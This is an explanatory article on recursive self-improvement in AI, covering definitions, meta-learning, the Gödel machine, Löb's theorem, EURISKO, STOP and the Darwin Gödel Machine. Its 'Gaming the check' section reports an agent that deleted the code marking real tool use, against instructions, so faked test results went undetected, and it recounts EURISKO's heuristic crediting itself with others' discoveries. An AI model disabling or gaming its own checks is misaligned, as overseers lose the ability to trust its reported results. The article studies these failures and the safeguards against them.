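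AlphaZero trained without anyone's help, but its update rule never changed and its progress didn't keep accelerating.

Acceleration can also happen without autonomy. A company might double its computing power one year and quadruple it the next, while people do all the research with the same methods. Cunningham and colleagues exclude this case by holding outside inputs fixed. Even under this restriction, acceleration doesn't require autonomy, because a constant staff of 100 researchers is also a fixed input.

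### Improving the procedure

In programming, recursion usually means that a function calls itself. A program can work out 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 by multiplying 4 by its own answer for 3, and so on down to 1. The LessWrong post *Is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy* observes that self-improving AI would be recursive in the sense that it modifies itself, which needn't involve calling itself. Mathematicians also call a sequence recursive when each term comes from the one before. This definition doesn't help much here because it already covers gradient descent, where each step starts from the weights that the last step left.

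The procedure criterion asks for more than this. Let w be the weights, U the procedure that updates them, and t the number of the round. Ordinary training and recursive improvement then look like this:

$$w_{t+1} = U(w_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (w_{t+1},\, U_{t+1}) = U_t(w_t,\, U_t)$$

The left-hand formula uses the same U in every round. In the right-hand formula, U has a subscript too, so each round produces both new weights and a new way of producing weights. This counts as improvement only if the new U is also better than the old one.

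Yampolskiy builds his classification around this difference. At his lowest level, self-modification, a program changes its own code without getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. At the next level, self-improvement, a program gets better, but the procedure that improves it stays the same. His examples include genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions using a fixed measure of fitness. Gains at this level shrink as the easy ones run out.

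Only the top level of Yampolskiy's scheme is recursive, meaning that the system "gets better at getting better". Buying more memory doesn't qualify, because it leaves the system no better at improving itself, but engineering a faster type of memory would. Yampolskiy knew of no working software at this level in 2015. In 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang still put virtually all language-model systems at the middle level and said that no deployed system had convincingly reached the top one. They also renamed the middle level "weak RSI", so they call some systems recursive that Yampolskiy would not.

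*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes three properties that needn't increase together: how long a change lasts, what the system can change, and how much of the loop it runs on its own. For example, one agent could keep its notes for years without changing its update procedure, while another could rewrite that procedure but discard the new version after an afternoon. Placing systems on a single ladder can therefore give the false impression that they gain all their abilities in a fixed order.

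Other authors are more permissive. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, call an agent recursive if it modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the updated version both for later tasks and for further modifications. They write one round as

$$U(A_t;\, D) \rightarrow A_{t+1}$$

where A is the agent and D contains nine design settings, such as where feedback comes from and which changes to accept. The agent has a subscript and the settings don't. An agent can therefore be recursive in this sense while the rules for accepting its changes stay as people wrote them. Part of the procedure may still improve, since the agent's own model and code can help to produce the next proposal.

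### Testing whether the improver got better

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of learning robots, gives a practical way to tell these cases apart, which is to check whether later learning uses some part of the process that the system itself has revised and kept. A robot that learns from failed attempts how to grip objects more reliably has improved, but it will learn its next skill the same way as before. If it rewrites the code that rewards good grips, keeps the new code and uses it to train its next set of behaviours, it has changed how it learns.

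A robot could pass this test with worse reward code, because the test requires only that the procedure change. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds a requirement about the result. A successor shows "recursive gain" if it can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a greater improvement with the same resources. Suppose program A used 100 hours of computing to produce program B, which scores 10 points higher than A. B shows recursive gain if it can produce a program 10 points better than itself in 80 hours. A program 12 points better than A wouldn't be enough, since it would be only 2 points better than B.

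A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions a computer can run, and some compilers also make programs run faster. Yampolskiy gives the example of a compiler that does this to its own code. With illustrative figures, he suggests it might gain 20% in efficiency the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. The compiler runs faster, but it doesn't find new ways to speed up a program, so each improvement is smaller than the last. It therefore improves the procedure in a narrow way but fails the test of recursive gain.

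*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) notes that among coding agents that modify themselves, an agent's benchmark score can diverge from the performance of its descendants. An agent that fixes other people's software well may still be bad at redesigning itself. People often make the mistake of treating an AI agent's own score as evidence of its ability to make improvements.

The paper separates two kinds of experiment. In a same-start comparison, researchers give an earlier and a later version of the improver identical starting material and see which does more with it. In an evolving-versus-frozen comparison, they run the whole loop twice, letting the improver change in one run and holding it fixed in the other. The second design shows whether those changes help over a run. But the two runs soon reach different states, so it doesn't show that a later improver would beat an earlier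 one from the same starting point.

Results can also depend on the underlying language model. In STOP, a language model improves a program that itself improves programs. The self-improved version helped when the language model was GPT-4, but not when it was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. So even a successful same-start comparison may hold only for the combination of improver and model that was tested.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes an experiment for robots in which an updated improver first revises a learning procedure, which researchers test on fresh, matched learners. The improver then produces two revised versions of itself, one using the knowledge it has acquired and one with its knowledge frozen. The version that used the acquired knowledge has to beat both the frozen version and the improver that produced it. This design addresses a weakness of simpler tests,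 in which an improver could look better just because it had another attempt.

Claims in this field need checking. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* gives the example of a system called HELIX. The title of the HELIX paper says that the model and harness evolve together, but the paper's limitations section states that the system does not train an updated model.

### When the evaluator can change too

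An improvement procedure includes a way to decide what counts as better, and this part is the riskiest to let a system change. Chen and colleagues divide their survey mainly by whether it stays fixed. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, leaving no fixed external standard to measure the system against. Nearly all the papers they cover study the bounded kind.

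If the single-weight model from earlier could edit its evaluator, it could replace the right answer, 6, with its own first answer, 2. Its measured error would drop to zero, but its weight would be unchanged and its answer would still be wrong.

On the other hand, a system may need a better evaluator to keep improving, as J-Zero did with its Judge. Telling a better evaluator from a more lenient one is difficult because that also requires some kind of evaluation. The J-Zero researchers used outside benchmarks to decide when to stop training, so their system wasn't open-ended in Chen and colleagues' sense even though its Judge changed.

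Some systems fall between the two categories. A program could improve its own update rule for years while using a fixed test to select which rules to keep. It would meet the procedure criterion but still have the outside anchor that Chen and colleagues associate with bounded improvement. Changing how a system learns is a separate step from changing what it counts as success, and is much easier to check.

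*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers agents that are programs and an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each proposed update in finite time. It proves that if the proposals can refer to themselves, no such gate can both accept every improvement and reject every change that isn't one.

A simple version of the argument shows why. Imagine a proposed program that starts by running the gate on a copy of itself:

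1. If the gate accepts the program, the program behaves badly from then on.
2. If the gate rejects it, the program behaves well.
3. The gate has to give one of these answers, and the program makes either answer wrong.

The paper's result also covers gates that use randomness with a bounded error rate, and it holds even if the proposer can't see the gate.

A system can still improve itself with a gate that is right most of the time. The theorem covers every possible program, including ones written to defeat the gate, but a laboratory has to judge only the proposals it receives. The guarantee is also possible again if people limit both the number of proposals and how long each evaluation runs. It then applies only to the score from those limited evaluations, and the paper shows that accepted updates can raise that score in every round while the true score falls. This would happen if a model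 memorised answers to a fixed set of 100 questions and forgot something useful each time.

### Learning how to learn

The best-known way for a machine to improve an update procedure is meta-learning, which means learning how to learn better by training on many tasks. In an inner loop, a learner trains on a task using an update procedure, and in an outer loop, another process changes that procedure based on how well the learner did.

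The single-weight model can show both. The inner loop is one step of gradient descent from w = 1, where the slope is −16, so a step size s gives a new weight of 1 + 16s. The error after that step is

$$(2(1 + 16s) - 6)^2 = (32s - 4)^2$$

With s = 0.1, the error after one inner step is 0.64. The slope of this error with respect to s is 2 × 32 × (32 × 0.1 − 4) = −51.2, so increasing s would reduce the error. The outer loop adjusts s using this slope. With an outer step size of 0.0001, it raises s to about 0.105, and the error falls to about 0.40. Further outer steps bring s towards 0.125, where a single inner step takes the weight to 3.

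An improved way of learning is better only for some range of tasks. The outer loop learned a step size of 0.125, which lets one inner step find the right weight for any example in which x = 2, whatever the answer is and wherever the weight starts. If x = 3, the same step size overshoots, and the distance from the right weight grows by a quarter at every step.

Researchers at Google DeepMind applied the idea on a much larger scale and reported the results in *Nature* in 2025. People usually design a reinforcement learning agent's update rule, but the team gave most of that work to a second neural network. In the inner loop, this network used an agent's recent predictions, actions and rewards to produce targets, and gradient descent moved the agent's outputs towards them. The outer loop ran a population of agents in many environments and adjusted the second network so that agents learning from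 its targets would earn more reward.

The resulting rule beat existing rules on a standard set of Atari video games. It also outperformed several leading methods on benchmarks that weren't used to discover it, so its advantage extended beyond Atari.

Whether this was recursive depends on which improvement is meant. The discovered rule changes how new agents learn, so the procedure for improving agents has improved. But the procedure for improving rules, an outer loop that people designed, stayed the same throughout, and the trained agents didn't help search for a better rule.

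Yampolskiy would probably put the work at his middle level, along with other meta-learning. He cites Yudkowsky's term for it, "non-recursive optimization", in which one component optimises a different one. By contrast, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) includes the discovery of better update rules in its account of current work on recursive improvement, because a better rule could increase the capability a system gains per unit of computing.

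### Does another level remove the fixed one?

A designer can add a third loop that improves the second, but however many loops there are, the outermost one stays fixed. In the example, people chose the outer step size of 0.0001. Another process could learn a better value, but then somebody would have to choose the step size for that process.

Each new loop also adds a lot of computation, because it has to run everything inside it to test a setting. If every loop needs 100 trials of the loop below, two extra loops mean 10,000 runs of the original learner and three mean a million. The extra loops would have to be very useful to justify that much computation, and a loop that improves how rules improve may not offer large gains.

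Another option is to have no separate levels, so that a program can change all of its own code, including the part that makes changes. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, changes its code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe its levels as collapsing into one, since the same proof has to account for all later changes. The machine's initial goal, axioms and code still come from outside, as does the standard for what counts as an improvement.

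The fixed part may not matter much. A computer's processor runs every program with the same small set of instructions, which hardly limits the programs people can write. But a fixed step size of 0.125 fails as soon as x changes from 2 to 3. Every known system has a fixed part, so it is more useful to ask how much that part restricts later improvement than whether it exists. Requiring a system to change everything about itself would probably exclude people too.

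Some fixed parts could be desirable. Yampolskiy asks whether a self-improving system should keep some parts unchanged, such as its goals or the module that verifies changes, and compares them to DNA sequences that are nearly identical across many species. A fixed evaluator limits what a system can become, but it also lets people check whether the system is still improving at what they wanted.

### What the "self" is

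The word "self" is no simpler to define than "recursive". If a program replaces most of its code over many rounds, it is unclear what counts as the "self" that improved. Yampolskiy suggests avoiding this problem by reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement", in which a system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

Genewein and colleagues give the word "self" even less weight. They use it in a purely structural sense, with no further philosophical implications, to mean only that the improvement process refers back to itself. They say the process could equally be called "recursive auto-improvement". Their definition doesn't require the machine to be a subject or to have an idea of itself, so Luntley's doubt about whether a system of modules can really learn doesn't apply.

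This still leaves open what counts as the "self", which people commonly define in three ways. It might be one running program, like Yudkowsky's seed AI. It might be a line of successor models, in which each model helps make the next but never changes itself. Or it might be a whole laboratory, with its staff, computers, test suites and models.

The choice of boundary can determine whether a system counts as having improved itself. Suppose a model writes a better program for cleaning training data, and the laboratory uses that program to train the next model. The original model's weights haven't changed, so that running program has not improved itself, but the line of models and the laboratory have. The laboratory would also have improved itself if a member of staff had written the program, so the claim is easy to satisfy when the boundary includes the whole laboratory. As with the school that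 taught itself French, the boundary has to be fixed before anyone looks at the evidence.

The self-improving system can still be defined broadly enough to include people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that recursive improvement can occur in a system of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for more. It also warns that greater use of AI doesn't by itself show that this is happening. For example, a laboratory could hand half its programming to agents without speeding up its research.

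Genewein and colleagues describe three routes by which recursive improvement might work, with names taken from human evolution:

- The genetic route changes the code and designs of AI systems, including their hardware. A model that finds a better network architecture for its successor takes this route.
- The memetic route works through data that saves later effort, such as proofs, software tools and notes. Systems can look these up or train on them.
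- The cooperative route works through specialisation. If a group of agents divides the work efficiently, it frees resources that it can spend on more agents and further specialisation.

People rely mostly on the memetic and cooperative routes because genetic evolution is slow. Einstein, for example, drew on earlier physics and needed other people to grow his food. AI systems can change their own designs much faster than a species can change its genes, so the genetic route might matter far more for them than for people. Cooperation is harder to assess. Genewein and colleagues think that today's groups of agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions, and that their gains often come from working in parallel.

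AlphaZero takes the memetic route in this scheme because it improves through the games it generates, while its code and design, the "genetic" part, stay fixed. That makes it recursive for Genewein and colleagues but mostly not for Yampolskiy. They agree on what AlphaZero does but disagree about whether generating better training data counts as improving the procedure when the way the system learns from that data never changes.

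### Five cases

An agent that edits its own harness is the hardest case to classify, because the answer depends on which part it edits. If it adds a tool for reading spreadsheets, it can do more kinds of work, but it will still write edits the same way. If it adds a tool that sorts its past failures by cause, and uses it to decide what to edit next, it has changed its improvement procedure. Comparing the old and new procedures from the same starting point could then show whether the change was for the better.

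The table applies only the procedure criterion. A system can fail it and still be very capable or need no supervision.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Does the improvement procedure improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | The weights | The loss and the update rule | No |
| A compiler that compiles itself | The compiler's own running code | The kinds of optimisation it can carry out | Slightly: it does the same job faster, until it can gain no more |
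| AlphaZero | The network's weights, and through them the strength of the search | The rules of the game, the search method and the update rule | Partly: the search provides better lessons, but the network learns from them in the same way |
| A learned update rule | The rule that trains the agents | The outer loop and the reward | Yes for training agents, no for finding rules |
| An agent that edits its harness | Prompts, tools, memory or code | Often the model's weights and the benchmark | Only if it uses the edited parts to make later edits, and those edits are better or take less work |

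## Programs that rewrite their own code

A program that can edit its own source code could also change how it makes edits, which would meet the procedure criterion most literally. Researchers have tried to build such programs since the 1970s. It is fairly easy to write a program that changes itself, but much harder to make it identify which changes are worth keeping.

### EURISKO

In the mid-1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting ideas in elementary mathematics. It started with some basic concepts about sets and a couple of hundred rules of thumb, called heuristics. One heuristic was to use the same value for both of a function's inputs, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. AM discovered the prime numbers, but then reached areas that its heuristics didn't suit, and it couldn't write new ones.

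In Lenat's next program, EURISKO, heuristics could examine other heuristics, change them and score their usefulness. In 1981 Lenat used EURISKO to design a fleet for a national tournament of a space-battle game, and the fleet won. A EURISKO fleet won again the next year, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat had regularly reviewed the program's results and steered it away from bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

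One heuristic that EURISKO wrote soon had almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that whenever another heuristic discovered something valuable, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could change all of EURISKO's code, so they could have tampered with any safeguard he wrote into the program. He therefore prevented them from changing a small part of the code.

Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained why the two programs worked at first and then stalled. AM stored each idea as a short piece of Lisp code, and a small change to the code often produced another sensible idea. For instance, two lists are equal if their first items match and the rest of the lists are equal. Removing the requirement that the first items match turns this into a definition of lists of the same length, which is a step towards the idea of number.

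Heuristics were longer than definitions, and a small change usually made them meaningless. If an improvement needs three changes at once and each part can change in ten ways, a definition with 5 parts has 10,000 possible three-change variants, while a heuristic with 50 parts has 19.6 million. Lenat designed a new language in which small changes to heuristics made sense more often, but EURISKO couldn't improve its own language in this way. Hall found the same limit in genetic programming, which evolves programs through random variation and selection.

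### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, relies on proofs instead of scores. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang set out the design in detail, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The machine starts with a program that works on its tasks and a second program that searches for proofs.
2. People supply axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, what it knows about its environment, and the rewards it can earn. The axioms also define its utility, which is the total reward it expects over the rest of its life.
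3. The proof searcher considers possible rewrites. For each one, it looks for a proof that switching to the rewrite at a certain time gives higher expected utility than not switching.
4. If it finds a valid proof before that time arrives, the machine carries out the rewrite. This can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher, but can't alter the clock or the incoming data.

The theorem it has to prove has the form

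$$u(\text{switch at } t) > u(\text{do not switch at } t), \qquad u = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau} r(\tau)\Big]$$

where r(τ) is the reward at time τ, and the sum covers the machine's remaining life.

Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and earns 1 point an hour. Rewriting its code would take 5 hours, during which it would earn nothing, but would raise its rate to 1.2 points an hour. With the rewrite, it would earn 95 × 1.2 = 114 points, compared with 100 if it kept its current code. With only 20 hours left, the same rewrite would be a mistake, because the machine would earn 18 points instead of 20.

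The option of not switching includes anything the machine might find by searching longer. Suppose the axioms imply that ten more hours of searching would produce a rewrite that earns 1.5 points an hour. Waiting would then give 10 points during the search and 85 × 1.5 = 127.5 afterwards, or 137.5 in total. If the first rewrite would delete the proof searcher, the machine couldn't prove that it should accept that rewrite. Schmidhuber calls the machine's changes "globally optimal" because the machine compares them with all later alternatives in this way. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent and that people can state the utility formally.

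Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change helps. Such a proof requires a formal description of everything the result depends on, and for most useful changes nobody can write one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a programming agent. The tool might help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on how the underlying language model was trained. No set of axioms describes a language model well enough to prove in advance which will happen.

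Searching for proofs is also slow. Schmidhuber showed that his search method is within a constant factor of the best possible, but such a factor can be enormous. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent system of this kind leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to skip some improvements because it can't prove they would help. If the axioms describe the hardware incorrectly, the machine can make a harmful change even though its proof is valid.

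### Trusting a successor

A further difficulty arises when a program evaluates a replacement that reasons as it does. Suppose program A is evaluating program B, which has the same axioms but searches for proofs faster. B acts only after proving that the action is harmless. To conclude that everything B does will be harmless, without checking B's future actions one by one, A needs a general principle that whatever its axioms prove is true.

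Löb's theorem rules this out. It states that if a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can already prove P. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If the system proves L, then P."

1. Suppose the system proves L. It can then also prove that it has proved L, and putting the two together gives P. So the system proves P.
2. If the system accepts "if I can prove P, then P is true", it follows that P is true.
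3. So if the system proves L, P is true. This is exactly what L states, and the system can follow the reasoning, so it has now proved L.
4. By the first step, it has also proved P.

A consistent system can't trust all its own proofs, because a system that did would prove that 0 = 1. This limits a program A that builds a better reasoner, B. A can trust B's proof that a particular action is harmless only if A could have proved the action harmless without B, which removes much of the reason to build B.

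A could safely approve a successor with weaker axioms, since a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation could then prove less than the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in 2013. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang mention a partial workaround in which the system assigns probabilities to its statements and needs only approximate trust in itself.

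Löb's theorem doesn't prevent every rewrite. A machine can prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same results as the old one without relying on proofs its later versions will produce. The theorem becomes an obstacle when a rewrite changes the part of the program that approves later rewrites, which is the case that matters most for recursive self-improvement. Practical systems hand work over to successors on evidence well short of proof, as people often do.

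### STOP

Eric Zelikman, who had led the work on STaR, built one of the first such systems, STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer), with three colleagues. STOP starts with a short program called an improver. The improver receives another program and a way to score it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. STOP then gives the improver its own code to improve, and scores each new version by how well it improves other programs on a set of test tasks.

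With GPT-4, the improver produced more elaborate search strategies, including a genetic algorithm. The language model, the test tasks and the scoring method stayed fixed. There were no gains with weaker models.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues object that the tasks in systems like STOP don't always require the skills a program needs to improve itself. A program could get better at the test tasks without getting better at rewriting itself.

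### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues try to avoid this mismatch in the Darwin Gödel Machine by working on coding agents, because an agent that edits its own code is doing a coding task. They assume that an agent that scores higher on coding benchmarks is also better at modifying itself.

Their first agent was deliberately simple. It had a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools. One ran commands, and the other viewed files and could change them only by replacing the whole file. The system then repeated a loop:

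1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt 200 in total.
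5. Every agent that still works joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The rule for choosing parents favours agents that score well and have few working children. With α as an agent's score and n as its number of working children, its weight in the draw is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become a parent.

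After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the sample of 50 tasks used to guide the search. It rose less on the full benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%, so the sample overstated the gain.

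The changes were ones a human programmer might have made. Agents learned to view part of a file and to replace specific text in it. They also began to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
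| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to recursion. When the first agent made all the changes, so that the improver stayed fixed, the SWE-bench score rose by 19 points, with the gains coming early and then tapering off. When the improver could change too, the score rose by 30 points. This is reasonable evidence that self-modification helped, but the full system cost about $22,000 to run and the fixed-improver version about $10,000. Some of the difference might disappear if both had the same budget.

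Removing the archive reduced performance more than keeping the improver fixed. So the larger contribution came from a part that people designed and the agents couldn't change. The researchers kept the archive and the selection rule fixed because letting the system evolve them might need exponentially more computing.

The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first SWE-bench agent scored 19.0% and the best one 59.5%. On Polyglot, where the search had used o3-mini to test agents, the same change left the best agent at 36.8%, barely above the first agent's 35.6%. The researchers take both results as signs that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot result fits better with the idea that the agent had learned to make up for weaknesses in o3-mini that a stronger coding model didn't share.

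### Gaming the check

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the language model. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool command without running it and made up the results, including reports that tests had passed.

To detect imitated tool use, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating tool use. The maximum score was 2, which required agents to use real tools throughout and avoid any imitation.

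One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem, for example by deleting invented tool results from the model's output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two rounds of changes by removing the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the check could no longer detect them.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that gaming was more frequent when it was visible. Hiding the code didn't prevent gaming entirely, because the check relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. Lenat had met a similar problem with the heuristic that got itself credited with other heuristics' discoveries, and he solved it by putting the evaluation where the program couldn't modify it. Both problems can arise without any intention to cheat, because a search that keeps whatever scores well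 will also keep changes that disable the scoring.

### Why a good agent can be a poor parent

The archive helped partly because an agent's score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their parents. The version that always built on the highest scorer ended more than 10 points below the full system.

Suppose agent A scores 45% and its children score 41%, 43% and 40%. Agent B scores 38%, but its children score 44%, 50% and 47%. B is the better starting point for further changes, even though A is the better programmer. B's code might be easier to change because it is tidier, or B might have a half-finished tool that a later agent completes. A's code may be full of tricks that raise its benchmark score but make the code harder to edit.

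The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses this idea to choose parents. It takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley and his notion of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. Ren and colleagues describe its central measure, clade-level metaproductivity, which scores an agent by how its whole clade performs. The machine's developers found that an agent's own benchmark score was only weakly related to this measure. They also reported that the machine produced better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine in less computing time.

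Judging an agent by how good its descendants are is closer to the idea of getting better at getting better, but the system must first produce and test some of those descendants, so it has little evidence about a new agent. The language model and the benchmark also stay fixed, and people wrote the rule for choosing parents.

### Changing the improver or the evaluator

Later systems let the search change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine held fixed. According to Zhou and colleagues, Hyperagents has one agent that does the tasks and a second, the meta-agent, that proposes improvements. The system can rewrite both agents. Gödel Agent, an earlier system, replaces its own functions while running. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits both systems with gains in more than one domain, which is some evidence that an editable improver can help beyond coding.

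The Mendel Gödel Machine compares how two agents from different branches handled the same task and uses the differences to guide an edit. This lets an agent benefit from a discovery that none of its ancestors made.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. If both could change at any moment, a rising score might mean only that the scoring had become more lenient. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang explain that the system works in separate periods to keep the scores stable, so agents within one period can compete on the same terms. This does not establish whether a new evaluator is better than the old one.

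### AlphaEvolve

All these systems change the code around a language model without changing its weights. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, has affected the training of the models themselves. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests each version with an automatic evaluator, and builds on the best ones.

Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models, had found a faster way to carry out a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. The operation ran 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

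These two figures also show how little more this improvement could yield. If the operation runs 1.23 times as fast, it takes about 19% less time. Since this saved 1% of the total, the operation must have taken up about 5% of training time. Even if it took no time, training would be only about 5% shorter than before the speedup.

AlphaEvolve improves any program people give it, provided they also supply an evaluator. It is well suited to making programs faster, because a computer can time a program and check that it still gives the right answer.

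| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its concepts and heuristics | A protected core of code, and the language for writing heuristics |
| Gödel machine (theory only) | All of its software | The hardware, clock and input; the starting axioms and utility come from people |
| STOP | The improver program | Language model, test tasks and scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and code | Language models, benchmark, archive and selection rule |
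| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and code | Language model, benchmark and selection rule |
| Hyperagents | The agent and the meta-agent that improves it | Language model and task scores |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agents and their evaluators | The evaluators within each period |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that people submit, including training code | The evaluator for each program |

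### The bootstrap fallacy

EURISKO and similar programs led many researchers to doubt that open-ended self-improvement is possible. Hall reports that they called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Their objection is weaker than the common claim that a machine can't build anything more complex than itself, because each machine in a series might build a slightly better successor even if the improvements eventually level off.

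Hall presents arguments on both sides. Every learning program he knew of had eventually stopped improving. Animals learn too, but chimpanzees will never build a machine as clever as a chimpanzee. Humans might have a similar but higher limit. Since every learner needs built-in assumptions, as described earlier, any learner may get stuck where its assumptions fail.

However, the same reasoning implies that evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, and it didn't. Hall finds the argument from science most convincing. Individual scientists have limited memories and fixed habits of thought, but science as a whole has repeatedly replaced its basic assumptions and shows no sign of an upper limit. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them.

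No limit has appeared so far, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Still, the Darwin Gödel Machine offers a small parallel to Hall's point about communities. Its score barely moved from 20% with a single line of agents, each building on the last, but reached 50% with an archive of many lines, some of them worse at first.

Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement would need a community of machines as capable as research scientists, and so would come more slowly than some people feared. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. Programming was then one of the weakest areas of AI but has become one of the strongest, which is why nearly all the newer self-modifying systems work on code.

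### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann had answered the stronger objection in the 1940s. Factory machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and over time give rise to more complex ones. He explained the difference by the critical level of complexity mentioned earlier, above which machines can build others at least as complex as themselves.

To show that a machine could at least reproduce itself, he designed one on paper. It floats among a supply of spare parts and consists of a constructor, a copier, a controller and a blueprint of the first three. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe how it works:

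1. The controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint.
2. The controller gives one copy to the constructor, which builds whatever the blueprint describes. In this case, that is another constructor, copier and controller.
3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

Von Neumann used the blueprint in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The blueprint therefore does not need to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on without end.

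The constructor will build anything that a blueprint describes, including a machine with an extra part. If an accident adds that part to the blueprint, the offspring has it and passes it on. A parent can therefore build a machine more complex than itself. But nothing in the design ensures that the extra part is useful, and most accidents would do harm. Something outside the machine, such as competition for parts, has to select the useful changes.

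The objection is right in a limited sense. If a program rewrites itself repeatedly with no randomness and no input, anyone could reproduce its millionth version from the first version and the number of rounds. A number up to a million takes about 20 binary digits, so by this measure the millionth version contains at most about 20 bits more information than the first, apart from a small constant. But as with self-training, the later version can be far more capable without containing much more information. Systems that test themselves against the world also take in new information, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does from every benchmark score.

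### Does self-improvement require self-knowledge?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that self-improvement has a threshold like von Neumann's, and that a system needs a kind of introspection to cross it. They use the term, without implying consciousness, for a system's ability to simulate its own workings and use the result to decide what to change.

The mathematical basis is Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any procedure f that turns one program's code into another's, there is a program e that behaves in the same way as f(e):

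$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

A program can be written as though it had access to its own code. An English sentence can likewise contain the instructions for reproducing itself: Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:" Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole sentence. As with von Neumann's blueprint, the same words are used once as an instruction and once as text to copy.

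The researchers choose an f that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates what happened, and modifies the code. Kleene's theorem then gives a program that does all this to itself. Their paper combines proofs about such programs with broader claims about AI:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A program can simulate, evaluate and modify its own code | Follows from Kleene's theorem, for a limited number of simulated steps |
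| Such a program can eventually turn itself into any other program | Proved, using an evaluator that accepts every change |
| A program that can deliberately change any part of itself without outside help must contain a description of itself | Proved, under the paper's assumptions |
| No procedure can tell correctly, for every possible successor, whether it is good enough | Proved |
| Self-improvement fades below some level of self-modelling and can continue above it | Conjecture |
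| Nobody has shown that current language models have crossed that level | The researchers' reading of mixed experiments |

The second claim poses a problem for safety, because if a program can rewrite every part of itself, no rule inside its code is certain to survive. The researchers conclude that a permanent safeguard has to be somewhere the program can't write, as Lenat found in practice. The theorem concerns what a program could turn into, and doesn't show that any of the changes would be improvements.

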